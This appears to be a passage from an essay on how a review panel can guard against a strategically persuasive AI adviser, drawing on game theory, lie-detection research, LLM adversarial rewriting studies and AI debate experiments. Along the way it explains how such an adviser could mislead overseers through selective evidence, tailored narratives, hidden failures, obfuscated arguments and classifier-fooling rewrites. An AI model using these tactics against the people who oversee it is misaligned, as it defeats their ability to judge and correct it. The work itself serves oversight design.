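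Their main example adapts easily to the dam. Suppose five independent tests bear on the grout plan, and each is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. Tests 1, 2 and 3 concern the foundation, and tests 4 and 5 concern the drain. The panel should approve the plan if at least three results are favourable. The adviser knows all five results but may show only two, and it can't fake any. There are 32 equally likely combinations of results, and the panel should approve in 16 of them.

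| What the panel accepts | Combinations it gets wrong | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 16 | 50% |
| Any two favourable results | 10 | 31% |
| Two neighbours (1–2, 2–3, 3–4 or 4–5) | 5 | 16% |
| Two from the same group ({1, 2, 3} or {4, 5}) | 4 | 12.5% |

If any two favourable results are enough, the adviser also wins in the ten combinations with exactly two favourable results. Requiring the two results to come from neighbouring tests prevents most of these wins, but it also rejects a good plan when only tests 1, 3 and 5 are favourable.

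The group rule never rejects a good plan. There are only two groups, so any three favourable results include two from the same group. A bad plan passes only if its two favourable results are in the same group, which is true of four combinations: 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 4–5.

Two foundation results are more convincing here than one foundation result and one drain result, but only because the adviser had fewer pairs to choose from. Of the plans that pass the group rule, 80% deserve approval, compared with 62% of those that pass when any two results will do.

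### Why no rule does better

If only tests 1, 2 and 3 are favourable, the adviser can show the panel any two of them. But it could show the same pair if those two were the only favourable results. The panel must therefore make a mistake in at least one case. If it accepts none of the three pairs, it rejects a good plan. If it accepts any of them, it will also approve a bad plan that has only that pair.

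The same argument applies to all ten combinations with exactly three favourable results. One mistake can account for several of them, because each pair belongs to three trios (1 and 2 belong to 1–2–3, 1–2–4 and 1–2–5). Three pairs cover at most nine of the ten trios, so a panel that accepts three pairs wrongly approves three bad plans and wrongly rejects at least one good one, making at least four mistakes. Accepting fewer pairs leads to at least six mistakes, and accepting more leads to at least four.

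Accepting some pairs only some of the time doesn't help either. If most of the plans that would rely on those pairs are good, the panel does at least as well by always accepting them. If most are bad, it does at least as well by never accepting them. (Choosing at random which claims to check is a different matter.)

So the panel can cut its error rate from 31% to 12.5% without keeping anything secret. Even when the adviser exploits the group rule as well as possible, it gets fewer bad plans approved. But no rule can get below 12.5% while the panel sees only two results. If the adviser may show three, the panel can insist on three and never be wrong. The word limits that weakened AI persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments therefore have a drawback, because a limit that stops an adviser from overwhelming the panel with claims may also stop it from proving a good case.

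Two other examples in the same paper suggest simpler rules. In one, a speaker wants to prove above-average performance over two tasks but can reveal only one score. A listener who accepts any score in the top half is wrong 25% of the time, while one who demands a score in the top third is wrong 17% of the time. In the other, the speaker wants to prove that at least two of three numbers are above the midpoint but can reveal only one. The listener is wrong 37.5% of the time if the speaker chooses which number to reveal, but 25% of the time if the listener names one in advance and counts only that one. A panel that lets its adviser choose the evidence should therefore demand stronger evidence, and sometimes the panel should choose the evidence itself.

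### Keeping to the rule afterwards

A rule is of little use if the panel drops it once the adviser has spoken. Suppose the adviser shows favourable results from tests 1 and 4. The panel is right to reject the plan, even though these results look as good as results from 1 and 2. An adviser with three favourable results always has a pair from the same group to show, so one that doesn't show such a pair has at most two. If the adviser does show 1 and 2, there is at least a two-thirds chance that the plan is good, so the panel is right to accept.

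Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, in every problem of this kind with a finite number of states, if the rule is optimal, the speaker has a best response that leaves the listener with no reason to depart from the rule.

The result can fail when the listener has more than two options. Their counterexample would fit the dam panel if it could also postpone its decision. Suppose that 60% of plans need extra monitoring, and that an adviser can prove that a plan needs it but not that a plan doesn't. The adviser likes plain approval best, then approval with monitoring, then postponement. The panel does best by requiring monitoring if the adviser admits the need and postponing otherwise. Every adviser whose plan needs monitoring will then admit it. A plan without an admission therefore doesn't need monitoring, so the panel will be tempted to approve it instead of postponing. If advisers expect the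 panel to do that, none of them will admit anything. A panel with a third option therefore needs a way to commit to its rule.

### A prosecutor who chooses the investigation

In the cases so far, the speaker chose among existing facts. A persuader can gain more influence by deciding which facts anyone will find out. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) describe a prosecutor who decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must report the full outcome. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and that 30% of defendants are guilty. She convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

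The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts the guilty 30% if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people and clears the other 40. An incriminated defendant is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty.

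Her error rate is 30%, the same as if she had never heard from the prosecutor. She now convicts 30 innocent people instead of acquitting 30 guilty ones. The prosecutor can't push the rate higher, because she could always acquit everyone, and she convicts only when the evidence makes a conviction at least as likely to be correct as an acquittal. But a prosecutor who knows her exact cutoff can keep all the benefit of the investigation.

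She could do better by committing to a stricter standard. If she convicts only when guilt is at least 75% likely, the prosecutor can incriminate at most 10 innocent people alongside the 30 guilty ones, and her error rate falls to 10%. This works only if she would really acquit someone who is 60% likely to be guilty, and setting the threshold in writing beforehand is one way to hold her to that. If no available investigation can reach 75%, she goes back to acquitting everyone.

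### Judges who ignore selection

A judge who forgets that someone chose the evidence can do worse than if she had heard nothing. Suppose that, in the five-test example, the panel should approve a plan only if at least four tests are favourable, and the adviser may show three. If all three are favourable, a naive panel treats them as a random sample, calculates a 75% chance that at least one of the other two is also favourable, and approves. But the adviser can find three favourable results in 16 of the 32 combinations, and only 6 of those have at least four. The naive panel is therefore wrong in 10 combinations, while a panel that rejected every plan would be wrong in only 6.

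A good rule still helps here. If the panel accepts only tests 1, 2 and 3 together or tests 1, 4 and 5 together, it is wrong in just three combinations.

A listener who ignores the speaker's strategy can also be too suspicious. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, a television producer wants a guest with strong views. Of the candidates, 20% are hawks, 20% are doves, 30% can pretend to be either and 30% have nothing to say. A producer who hears a dovish opinion might count everyone who could have voiced it, the doves and all the pretenders, and conclude that the candidate has only a 40% chance of being sincere. If she treated hawkish opinions the same way, she would turn everyone away and be wrong about the 40% who have real views. But some pretenders may pose as hawks instead. If they split evenly, each opinion is sincere four times out of seven, so she should invite anyone who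 voices one. She is then wrong only about the 30% who are pretending.

Real people seem to allow for selection, but not enough. In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) had 540 students play games based on Glazer and Rubinstein's work. A sender held two cards numbered from 1 to 9, and the receiver was supposed to accept only if they added up to at least 11. When senders could make claims but show no evidence, receivers were right 52% of the time. When senders also had to reveal one card of their choice, receivers were right 77% of the time, close to the 81% that the best rule would achieve.

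The rule for receivers is to accept only a 7 or higher, because a sender will show the better card. Senders who claimed a good hand showed the better card 96% of the time. Receivers mostly understood this but still accepted a 6 more than 40% of the time, when rejecting it would have been better.

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, a newer experiment in which senders picked true evidence from a larger pool, also found that the theory's main predictions held (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026). In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could disclose two attributes rather than one revealed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to be suspicious of any omission. The receivers did not become more suspicious, so a persuader that learned this from experience could withhold unfavourable information and lose little by it.

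### How people use a rule against lying

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) turned the prosecutor's problem into a game for 384 students. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. Before seeing the ball, the sender publicly announced a plan for what to report for each colour. The plan then applied with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%; otherwise, the sender could secretly change it after seeing the ball.

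Some senders could lie, while others could only tell the truth or send an empty message. The researchers measured how much a perfectly rational receiver could learn from these messages, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the colour every time):

| Chance that the plan applies | Lying allowed: theory | Lying allowed: observed | No lying: theory | No lying: observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
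| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The rule against lying works best when the sender can't commit to a plan. Without commitment, a sender who sees a red ball will report it, so an empty message means the ball is probably blue. But a sender who can commit may plan never to report a red ball and to report a blue one only half the time. An empty message then leaves the receiver at 50–50. In theory, the sender does as well this way as by lying.

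Few students were that cunning. When the plan applied 80% of the time, about a third of the strategies looked as if the sender could not commit, which the researchers call commitment blindness. Under the rule against lying, these senders revealed far more than they needed to. Receivers weren't perfectly rational either, but most guessed red once the evidence passed some personal cutoff. Based on their actual guesses, the gap between the two rules at full commitment was still large (0.68 against 0.22).

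In this experiment, banning lies helped receivers more than the theory predicts, but only because senders made mistakes. An AI system trained on verdicts might well stop making those mistakes. The dam panel should therefore be wary if the adviser's developer has a policy of never releasing raw readings, because the panel then learns nothing from missing readings, which it could otherwise treat as a bad sign.

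The researchers also ran a version in which receivers had to be 75% sure before guessing red was worthwhile. The results fitted the theory, which predicts that persuaders reveal more information when the standard is stricter.

### Persuasion by interpretation

A persuader can also argue about what facts people already know mean. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, assume that people adopt the explanation that makes the known facts most likely, out of those they have heard, and don't think up new ones.

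Their example is about an entrepreneur's startups, but it works equally well for grouting. Suppose grouting failed at the first two comparable dams and succeeded at the next three. If the success rate never changed, and every rate was equally plausible beforehand, the next repair has a 57% chance of success. The adviser argues that a new grout mix came in after the second failure, so only the last three repairs count, which raises the estimate to 80%.

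The adviser's story also fits the record better. The chance of this exact sequence is 1.7% if the success rate was constant and 8.3% if it changed after the second repair. A panel that judges stories by how well they fit the record will prefer the adviser's story even if it is false, and even if someone has already told the panel the truth.

Part of that advantage is unfair, because the adviser saw the record before deciding where to put the break. If the panel treats all four possible places for the break as equally likely, the idea that something changed fits about 2.3 times as well as a constant rate, rather than five times. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people don't make this correction or allow for the speaker's bias, though their main results still hold if people demand a better fit from biased speakers.

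Reinterpreting the facts can raise belief in a conclusion only so far. Suppose the conclusion has a prior probability of *p*, and the facts have a probability of *q* under the explanation the panel already holds. A rival explanation has to make the facts at least that likely, so it can't raise belief above *p*/*q*. In one of the paper's examples, an investor thinks that 20% of funds are good and that a fund had a 35% chance of high returns last year. On his own reading of the returns, a high-return fund has a 43% chance of being good. A broker can raise that to 57% at most, which is still enough to make him invest.

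The limit is looser when the facts are surprising, because *q* is then small. More data can therefore make a panel easier to mislead, since a long, noisy record offers more patterns to explain. Data that arrives after the explanation is a better test. In his management book *Good to Great*, Jim Collins picked 11 companies with 15 exceptional years on the stock market, then explained what had made them great. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that a real change in the companies explained their returns eight times as well as a constant average did. Over nearly 20 more years, the companies did slightly worse than the market. With those years included, a real change explains the returns 25% less well than a constant average.

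Ispano (2023), in *The perils of a coherent narrative*, finds that making the adviser explain in advance what each possible result would mean always limits the adviser but can still leave a credulous listener worse off. Suppose that 30% of repairs are sound, and that a test gives the right answer 75% of the time. A panel that reads the test correctly is right 75% of the time. If the adviser explains the result afterwards, it can present either result as good news. A panel that accepts any explanation consistent with how often each result occurs will then approve every repair and be right 30% of the time.

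If the adviser has to explain what the results would mean before they arrive, it can't call both results good. It will call the more common one good, although that is the bad result. The panel then approves after bad results, rejects after good ones and is right only 25% of the time. In most other cases, an advance explanation either helps the panel or does it no harm. But the panel would be safer if it decided for itself, before the results arrive, what each one would mean. Leaving this to the adviser is risky even if the adviser doesn't know what the results will be. In Aina's *Tailored Stories*, a persuader who neither controls nor knows the data can shift beliefs a great deal by offering several explanations and letting the listener adopt whichever one fits the data.

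### Where real panels differ

The group rule works because the panel knows there are exactly five tests. Suppose instead that the adviser can run as many simulations as it likes, and that each has a 10% chance of making a bad plan look good. The adviser has an 8% chance of finding two favourable results to show with five runs, and a 97% chance with 50. A panel that doesn't know how many runs there were can't tell these two cases apart from the results it is shown.

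The model also treats the tests as independent and equally important. The dam's seepage readings all come from the same two dry years, so three favourable readings may provide little more evidence than one. The panel also hasn't agreed how many favourable facts would make the repair safe. Even if it had, it couldn't search for the best rule by listing every possible state, as Glazer and Rubinstein can with 32 combinations.

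A simulation result is only a claim to a panel that can't rerun the simulation, and it becomes evidence in the model's sense once someone independent reproduces it. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge relies on a similar guarantee, because the law requires the prosecutor to report everything the investigation finds. Without that duty, the prosecutor could run several investigations and report only the most damning one, and a judge who didn't know this could end up worse off than if she had ignored the evidence.

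Finally, most of these models have one listener, while the dam panel has five members who start from different beliefs. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that a persuader can sometimes win over two people with different beliefs by giving each a separate explanation in private, when no single public explanation would convince both. The panel is partly protected because all its members read the same document, but it would lose that protection if the adviser could answer members' questions privately.

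## Which tests still work when everyone knows them

The dam panel can insist on two favourable results from the same group of tests, but that rule helps only because the adviser can't invent results. An adviser that can lie will claim whatever the rule requires. But a test that everyone knows can still stop some liars. They may not work out which answers pass, they can't prepare for a check they can't predict, and some requirements are harder to meet by lying than by telling the truth.

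### Complicated questions

Glazer and Rubinstein (2014), in *Complex Questionnaires*, ask how an organisation that can't verify any answers might still make cheating difficult. The organisation wants to accept every honest applicant who qualifies and reject every honest one who doesn't. A cheat ignores the truth and tries to give answers that pass. He has never seen a successful application, but he learns of some patterns among them, much as a job seeker might hear that everyone a firm hires speaks French. He then picks at random among the answers that fit all of these patterns.

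Suppose the organisation wants scholars who are interested in at least two of three fields: law, economics and history. If it asks about each field directly, there are eight possible sets of answers, and four pass. A cheat who sees no pattern succeeds half the time, but one who sees links between pairs of answers notices that every successful applicant who said no to one field said yes to the other two. Only the four passing sets fit that pattern, so he always succeeds.

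The organisation could ask about three books instead. Each book spans two of the fields, and a scholar knows it only if she is interested in both. A qualified scholar therefore knows either one of the books or all three. One answer now reveals nothing about any other one, so a cheat who looks at pairs can again only guess. But any two answers still determine the third, and a cheat who notices this always passes.

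| What the cheat can see | Direct questions | Questions about books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No patterns | 50% | 50% |
| Links between two answers | 100% | 50% |
| Links among three answers | 100% | 100% |

The organisation can cut the chances of a cheat who looks at pairs from 50% to a third by adding four questions, each of which only one type of qualified scholar would answer yes. The protection grows very quickly with more types of acceptable applicant. Suppose there are eight types, and the questionnaire asks whether the applicant belongs to each group of four that includes the first type. That makes 35 questions, and no single answer determines another. A cheat who looks only at pairs would pass about once in four billion attempts, but one who can see how seven answers together determine an eighth would pass every time.

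Complexity therefore works only if the cheat is less observant than the designer assumed. Glazer and Rubinstein say that a cheat who knew all the acceptable answers would always win. They also assume that he never thinks about what the questions are for. If he knew that the organisation wanted people with broad interests, he could imagine such a person and answer as she would. The dam adviser knows that the panel wants a safe dam, and probably knows more than the panel about what a safe repair looks like. If it is better at spotting patterns than the people who wrote the test, a more complicated test may mainly confuse honest advisers and the panel.

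Publishing the conditions can make cheating even easier. *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2012) begins with a customer trying to enter a full bar in Tel Aviv. When the hostess explained that only people meeting a friend inside could still come in, the customer learned which lie to tell and claimed to have a friend there.

In the model, a speaker whose true answers break a published rule changes the offending answer and tries again. The wording of the rules therefore matters, even when two wordings would pass the same answers. Suppose an employer wants people who have the same attitude, positive or negative, to each of three scenarios. If the rule is "your second and third answers must match your first", anyone can see how to pass.

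The employer could instead arrange the scenarios in a circle and require that whenever two neighbouring answers differ, the next answer around the circle must match the second of the pair. As before, only three identical answers pass. But someone whose true answers are positive, negative, negative would change them to positive, positive, negative, which breaks the rule at another point in the circle. Further repairs of this kind would take him through all six mixed combinations and back to where he started. Glazer and Rubinstein call this a "circle of lies".

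One experiment tested a similar set of rules on people who had taken a course in game theory. Participants first answered three questions about themselves, such as whether they were born on an odd or even day of the month. They then saw six rules and had to give answers that would get them into a lottery, knowing that nobody could check their answers.

| Participants' original answers | Share who then gave passing answers |
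| --- | --- |
| Already passed | 80% |
| Failed, but the rules pointed to a passing set | 54% |
| Failed, and the rules pointed to another failing set | 36% |

The wording clearly affected how well people lied. Even so, more than a third of the people it was meant to trap passed, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Those who passed took a median of 317 seconds, compared with 125 for people whose original answers already passed. An AI system wouldn't need the extra three minutes, because there are only eight combinations to try.

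### Checks that nobody can predict

Random checking can work even against a quick, observant liar. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004), a lawyer argues that his client should go free because two witnesses contradict each other. The judge wants to release the suspect only if they really do, but she has time to check only one testimony. If the lawyer knows which one she will check, he can describe it accurately and lie about the other.

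The judge does better by making the persuader describe both testimonies and then tossing a coin to decide which to investigate. If the witnesses contradict each other, he can tell the truth and win. If they agree, he has to misdescribe at least one testimony, and the judge has at least a 50% chance of investigating one he misdescribed.

Suppose, for example, that each witness could have given any of ten equally likely accounts. The two accounts match in 10 of the 100 combinations. Tossing a coin leads to the wrong decision in 5 combinations on average, while the best predictable rule leads to the wrong decision in at least 9.

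Random checks also help in the earlier game with three hidden numbers. A listener who named one of the numbers in advance was wrong 25% of the time. The error rate falls to 19% if the speaker must first say which two numbers are above the midpoint and the listener then checks one of those two at random.

The panel couldn't improve its rule for choosing among true facts by accepting some pairs of results only some of the time. Randomly choosing which claim to check does help, because the adviser has to commit to its claims before anyone knows which one the panel will check. As long as the adviser can't change its claims afterwards, the panel can publish the whole procedure, including the odds, because the adviser can't predict a fair coin toss no matter how capable it is.

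Random checks don't always produce fewer errors than a fixed demand, though. In the example with two task scores, checking one at random gives an error rate of 25%, compared with 17% for demanding a score in the top third. A speaker with a poor average can report one score accurately and exaggerate the other, and a random check will miss the exaggeration half the time.

The dam adviser might also need only one lie. If its plan makes 200 claims and the panel checks ten at random, the panel's chance of finding at least one false claim depends on how many there are:

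| False claims among 200 | Chance that ten random checks find one |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 41% |
| 40 | 90% |

Random checks often expose an elaborate fiction, but they often miss a single crucial falsehood in a mostly accurate plan. The panel should therefore always check the few claims that safety depends on and check the rest at random.

The liars in Glazer and Rubinstein's model also have nothing to lose by trying. Dropping random rubric items in AI training has the same weakness, since a trick that often works still raises the average reward. An overseer could penalize lies that are discovered. Suppose approval is worth 100 points to the adviser, rejection is worth nothing, and a single lie has a 5% chance of discovery. Lying then benefits the adviser on average unless the penalty exceeds 1,900 points. A penalty that large might also discourage an honest adviser from proposing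 anything, because one of its 200 claims could be mistaken.

### Coaching liars

Psychologists have tested more directly whether criteria still work when people know them, by explaining a lie detection method to liars. One such method is criteria-based content analysis (CBCA), which German psychologists developed for judging children's testimony in sexual abuse cases. According to Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022), in *Verbal Lie Detection*, trained raters look for 19 features that should be more common in true accounts. Some, such as unexpected complications, are supposedly hard to invent. Liars avoid others, such as correcting themselves, because they think these sound suspicious.

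Truth tellers get higher CBCA scores than liars, but not by much. Among adults, the average gap is 0.55 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen truth teller outscores a randomly chosen liar about 65% of the time.

The gap between truth tellers' and liars' scores on Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) can disappear when liars know the criteria. In *The effect of informing liars about Criteria-Based Content Analysis*, Vrij, Kneller and Mann (2000) asked 45 people to describe a videotaped event. Some had seen the video, and others had only an outline and had to pretend they had seen it. Liars who learned about CBCA beforehand scored higher than other liars and about as high as truth tellers. A CBCA expert judged most of the informed liars to be truthful.

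A larger experiment with 180 children and students suggests that this takes little coaching. In Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues' *Let Me Inform You How to Tell a Convincing Story*, participants told an interviewer that somebody had come in during a game and wiped a blackboard, which was true for only about half of them. Everyone heard that a detailed story would be more convincing. Half were also coached for less than ten minutes, and the liars among them learned to invent dialogue, pretend that something unexpected had happened and admit to forgetting small things.

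With only the basic advice, truth tellers averaged 6.50 out of 15 on CBCA and liars 5.80. With the full coaching, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But the experiment didn't clearly establish that coaching had narrowed the gap, and coaching didn't raise the scores of children aged six to eight. The result still fits the earlier one, and CBCA had little accuracy to lose, since even without full coaching it classified only 60% of participants correctly.

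### Details that someone can check

*Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars* describes the dilemma behind the verifiability approach. Liars want to give plenty of detail because it makes a story believable, but an investigator might check the details, so they often give ones that nobody can check. A rater can therefore count the details that an investigator could check, such as a named companion, a card payment or a place with a security camera.

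Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014) tested whether looking for verifiable details still helps to detect liars who know about the method. They collected written statements from 44 people who had committed a mock crime and lied about it, and from 43 innocent people who told the truth. Half the participants learned beforehand that investigators would look at whether their details were verifiable. Truth tellers who knew this added more checkable details but liars didn't, so explaining the method made it work better.

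The effect is still modest. A meta-analysis, *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021), put the difference between truth tellers and liars at 0.49 standard deviations across 28 comparisons. Assuming bell curves again, a truth teller gives more checkable details than a liar about 64% of the time. The review by Vrij and colleagues put the difference at 0.42 ordinarily and 0.80 when interviewers ask for checkable details. A difference of 0.80 raises the 64% to about 71%. Differences of this size are useful as one clue among several, but far too weak to decide a case.

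Much of the research also comes from a few laboratories, and the meta-analysis calls for independent replications. It found a smaller effect when participants had an incentive to appear credible, as a strategic persuader always does.

Counting checkable details also doesn't establish that they are true. A liar who knew that nobody would check could name a witness who doesn't exist. The method works on people who take the threat of checking seriously, but an adviser trained on repeated verdicts would eventually learn whether anyone checks. The panel therefore has to check details at least sometimes, and at random.

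A liar can also give true, checkable details about everything except the lie. The dam adviser could supply receipts for drilling equipment and say nothing checkable about the foundation. The panel should ask for evidence on the point in dispute and give no credit for verified facts that don't bear on it.

Interviewers can also make lying harder by holding back evidence. If they know that a suspect collected a package at a station, they can first ask where he was that day, and a liar may deny having been there. Liars who know the tactic admit more, but still less than truth tellers. The method combines secrecy with evidence that can contradict a lie. Similarly, an adviser may know that the panel holds back some readings, but not which claims they would contradict.

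### What changes when AI helps the liar

Tests that judge only how a story is told can still work when liars know them. In *The Efficacy of Using Countermeasures in a Model Statement Interview*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2020) asked 201 students in Lebanon, Mexico and South Korea to describe a real or invented trip. Some first read research explaining that truth tellers mention more complications, such as broken air conditioning, while liars mention more things that everybody knows about a place. The liars who had read this still didn't sound like truth tellers.

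Perhaps they hadn't understood the research or couldn't apply it under pressure. Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2022) tested these possibilities in two more experiments, reported in *The Effect of Using Countermeasures in Interpreter-Absent and Interpreter-Present Interviews*. They made the explanation clearer, let participants bring notes and used interpreters, whose translations gave people time to think. Again, they found no sign that liars adjusted successfully. People can therefore know a criterion without being able to meet it, and the CBCA coaching may have worked better because participants rehearsed their stories.

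A language model can adjust a liar's story to fool a particular kind of judge. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) had GPT-4-turbo rewrite invented autobiographical stories to make them seem true. People can normally tell such stories from true ones at better than chance by judging only how detailed they are. They did no better than chance on rewrites tailored to human judges, and a computer classifier's accuracy fell to 51% on rewrites tailored to it. Rewrites aimed at the wrong kind of judge were less successful, and classifiers still got 63% to 78% right when the stories were tailored to humans.

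Feedback makes the model more effective. In an experiment reported in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026), people and a language model, Llama 3.3, rewrote statements that a classifier had judged correctly with high confidence. They had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's verdict and confidence after each. Llama 3.3 got 90.6% of lies accepted as true, compared with 52.7% for people. It reached its best result in 2.4 attempts on average, compared with 4.2 for people.

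The model mostly failed at the opposite task, making only 4.2% of true statements look false, while people managed 52.2%. Pfründer and colleagues think the model makes generic changes that signal truth, whereas people deliberately use cues to deception. That limitation wouldn't hinder an adviser that only has to make its plans sound true.

In both experiments, the judges saw only text, and nobody checked any facts. A model can make an invented trip to Italy read like a memory, but it can't add the traveller's name to the airline's records. The next experiment should test whether liars with AI help can get past an investigator who follows up their details. They might succeed by choosing details that are hard to check or by forging documents, so the advantage of checking may not last.

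### When a known criterion keeps its value

All these results fit one condition: a known criterion keeps its value when meeting it costs a false case more than a true one. The cost includes effort, money and the risk of discovery. If approval is worth *b* to the persuader, and meeting the criterion costs *c_T* when its claim is true and *c_F* when it is false, the criterion separates the two perfectly when

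*c_T* < *b* < *c_F*

A test can still work when everyone knows it if meeting its criterion is worth the effort for an honest persuader but not for a dishonest one. A complicated questionnaire creates this difference in effort by making a dishonest persuader search for answers that an honest one already knows. The difference disappears when the persuader can search with almost no effort. Coaching and language models similarly reduce the effort of inventing realistic detail. Checking whether the details are true is different, because a more fluent liar still has to get false details past the check.

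Publishing a criterion can help when it tells honest people what to provide, even if some false cases get through. Suppose half of all repair plans are sound, and 50% of sound plans and 30% of unsound ones happen to include the evidence the panel wants. A plan with that evidence is then sound 62.5% of the time.

| After the panel publishes the criterion | Sound plans that meet it | Unsound plans that meet it | Plans meeting it that are sound |
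| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The evidence is hard to fake | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Anyone can meet the criterion | 90% | 90% | 50% |

The gap in costs also has to be large enough for the stakes. A document that isn't worth forging for a small grant may be worth forging for a dam contract.

#### "The method has worked at comparable dams"

The dam panel's current wording of item 3 lets an unsound plan meet it as easily as a sound one, because the adviser only has to write a few paragraphs about successful projects. The panel could require the name of each dam and a contact at its owner, then telephone some of the owners at random, which would make it risky to invent a success.

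A real success at another dam doesn't show that grouting will work at this one. An adviser can cite the same list of dams for a sound plan or an unsound one, so checking the list does little to tell them apart. The panel needs to define "comparable" itself, for instance as earth dams on the same kind of rock, and ask for every comparable dam where someone tried grouting, including the failures. If grouting tends to fail on that rock, an adviser arguing for it then has to hide failures that those dams' owners know about.

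#### "The repaired dam keeps a safety margin"

The adviser can easily claim a good safety margin for item 2, whether or not the margin exists. To check the claim, the panel could make the adviser submit its simulation and original readings first, then draw flood and earthquake scenarios at random and have an outside engineer run them. Suppose there are ten plausible scenarios, and the adviser can adjust a weak design to survive any three. If the panel announces two beforehand, the adviser can prepare for both. If the panel draws two after the submission, the weak design survives both only about 7% of the time (3/10 × 2/9), while a sound design survives any two.

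The ten scenarios still test the repair inside the adviser's simulation. If the simulation relies on seepage readings from two dry years, a weak repair might pass all ten. A trial would be harder to fake. The contractor could grout one section, raise the reservoir under supervision and let an independent engineer measure the leakage before the panel votes on the rest. But an honest adviser would also have to spend time and money on the trial, and the dam would keep seeping in the meantime.

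## Setting persuaders against each other and adding judges

The dam panel can't run the adviser's simulation, so it needs someone else to find the conditions under which a weak repair fails. In a debate, a second AI system does that job. One copy of the adviser argues for the grout plan, another argues against it, and each earns a reward only if the panel sides with it.

Adding an opposing persuader is the most direct reply to the adaptive-adversary objection. The opponent knows the rubric, the vote count and the members as well as the adviser does. Like the equally capable defender that Christiano imagined, it can probably tell which drafts will mislead the panel, and it has a reason to warn the members. It can also rerun the simulation with a full reservoir, which the head of finance couldn't do as devil's advocate.

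### What debate assumes

Debate rests on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) put it in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. Suppose the side with the true answer wins with probability *p* when both sides argue as well as they can. The side with the false answer then wins with probability 1 − *p*, so a debater that can choose its answer has a better chance of winning with the true one whenever *p* is above one half.

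The verdicts can still be poor. If *p* is 0.55, a debater wins 10 percentage points more often by defending the truth, which may be enough to teach it honesty over thousands of debates. But a panel that holds a single debate will be wrong 45% of the time. A developer who only wants a useful training signal needs a much smaller advantage for the truth than the dam panel does.

Carro and colleagues tested a version of the assumption on 145 questions without a correct answer, such as moral dilemmas. They recorded which side each of four AI models favoured, then had the models debate one another before an AI judge. Models were more persuasive when they defended the side they had favoured. However, when another AI judge compared a model's arguments for both sides, it tended to rate those against the model's own view higher. The advantage came from believing a claim rather than from its truth,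 so a sincerely mistaken debater might have it too.

The assumption looks weakest for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments whose flaw neither side can locate. Suppose the adviser defends a bad plan with a 200-step calculation in which each step looks 99.5% likely to be right. If mistakes are independent, such a calculation has no mistakes only 37% of the time (0.995²⁰⁰). The opponent can truthfully say that the calculation probably contains a mistake, but if the opponent can't say where, the members have no particular step to check. They also can't reject every such calculation, because an honest adviser's may be as long and look the same.

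In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a variant called prover-estimator debate to reduce this problem. One debater breaks the argument into steps, and the other estimates how likely each step is to be right instead of having to find the mistake.

### Manipulative styles in front of human judges

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debater can win people over with style. It used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and the judge had not read the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a particular bias, by using jargon, using fallacies, adding length or relying on information the judge had heard early on. Each of 369 people judged one of the resulting 68 debates.

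Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used a manipulative style, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The longer speeches also contained an extra reason, so their effect may not be due to style alone.

Only 30% of people could say afterwards which side was manipulated. Those who could had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting the manipulation may have protected them. It's also possible that rejecting a side's case made people more likely to call that side biased, because Liu and colleagues asked about the manipulation after the verdict.

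The experiment left out the main protection that debate is supposed to offer, an opponent with an incentive to translate jargon and point out fallacies. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent was still answering the plain version and couldn't respond to the jargon or the fallacy in the new one.

On the other hand, nobody had trained the debaters to win. They used the styles they were told to use, and the researchers screened the rewritten debates on six AI judges, not on people, keeping a debate only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. A debater trained on human verdicts might find something that works better. The 8.6 points are the effect of an unanswered trick by an untrained debater. The effect could be larger or smaller if a trained debater faced a trained opponent.

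People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order, but each story used only one order, so the gap may come from differences between the two pairs of stories. Overall, people were right only about half the time. The stories were deliberately hard, since the innocent suspect was the one earlier readers had suspected most.

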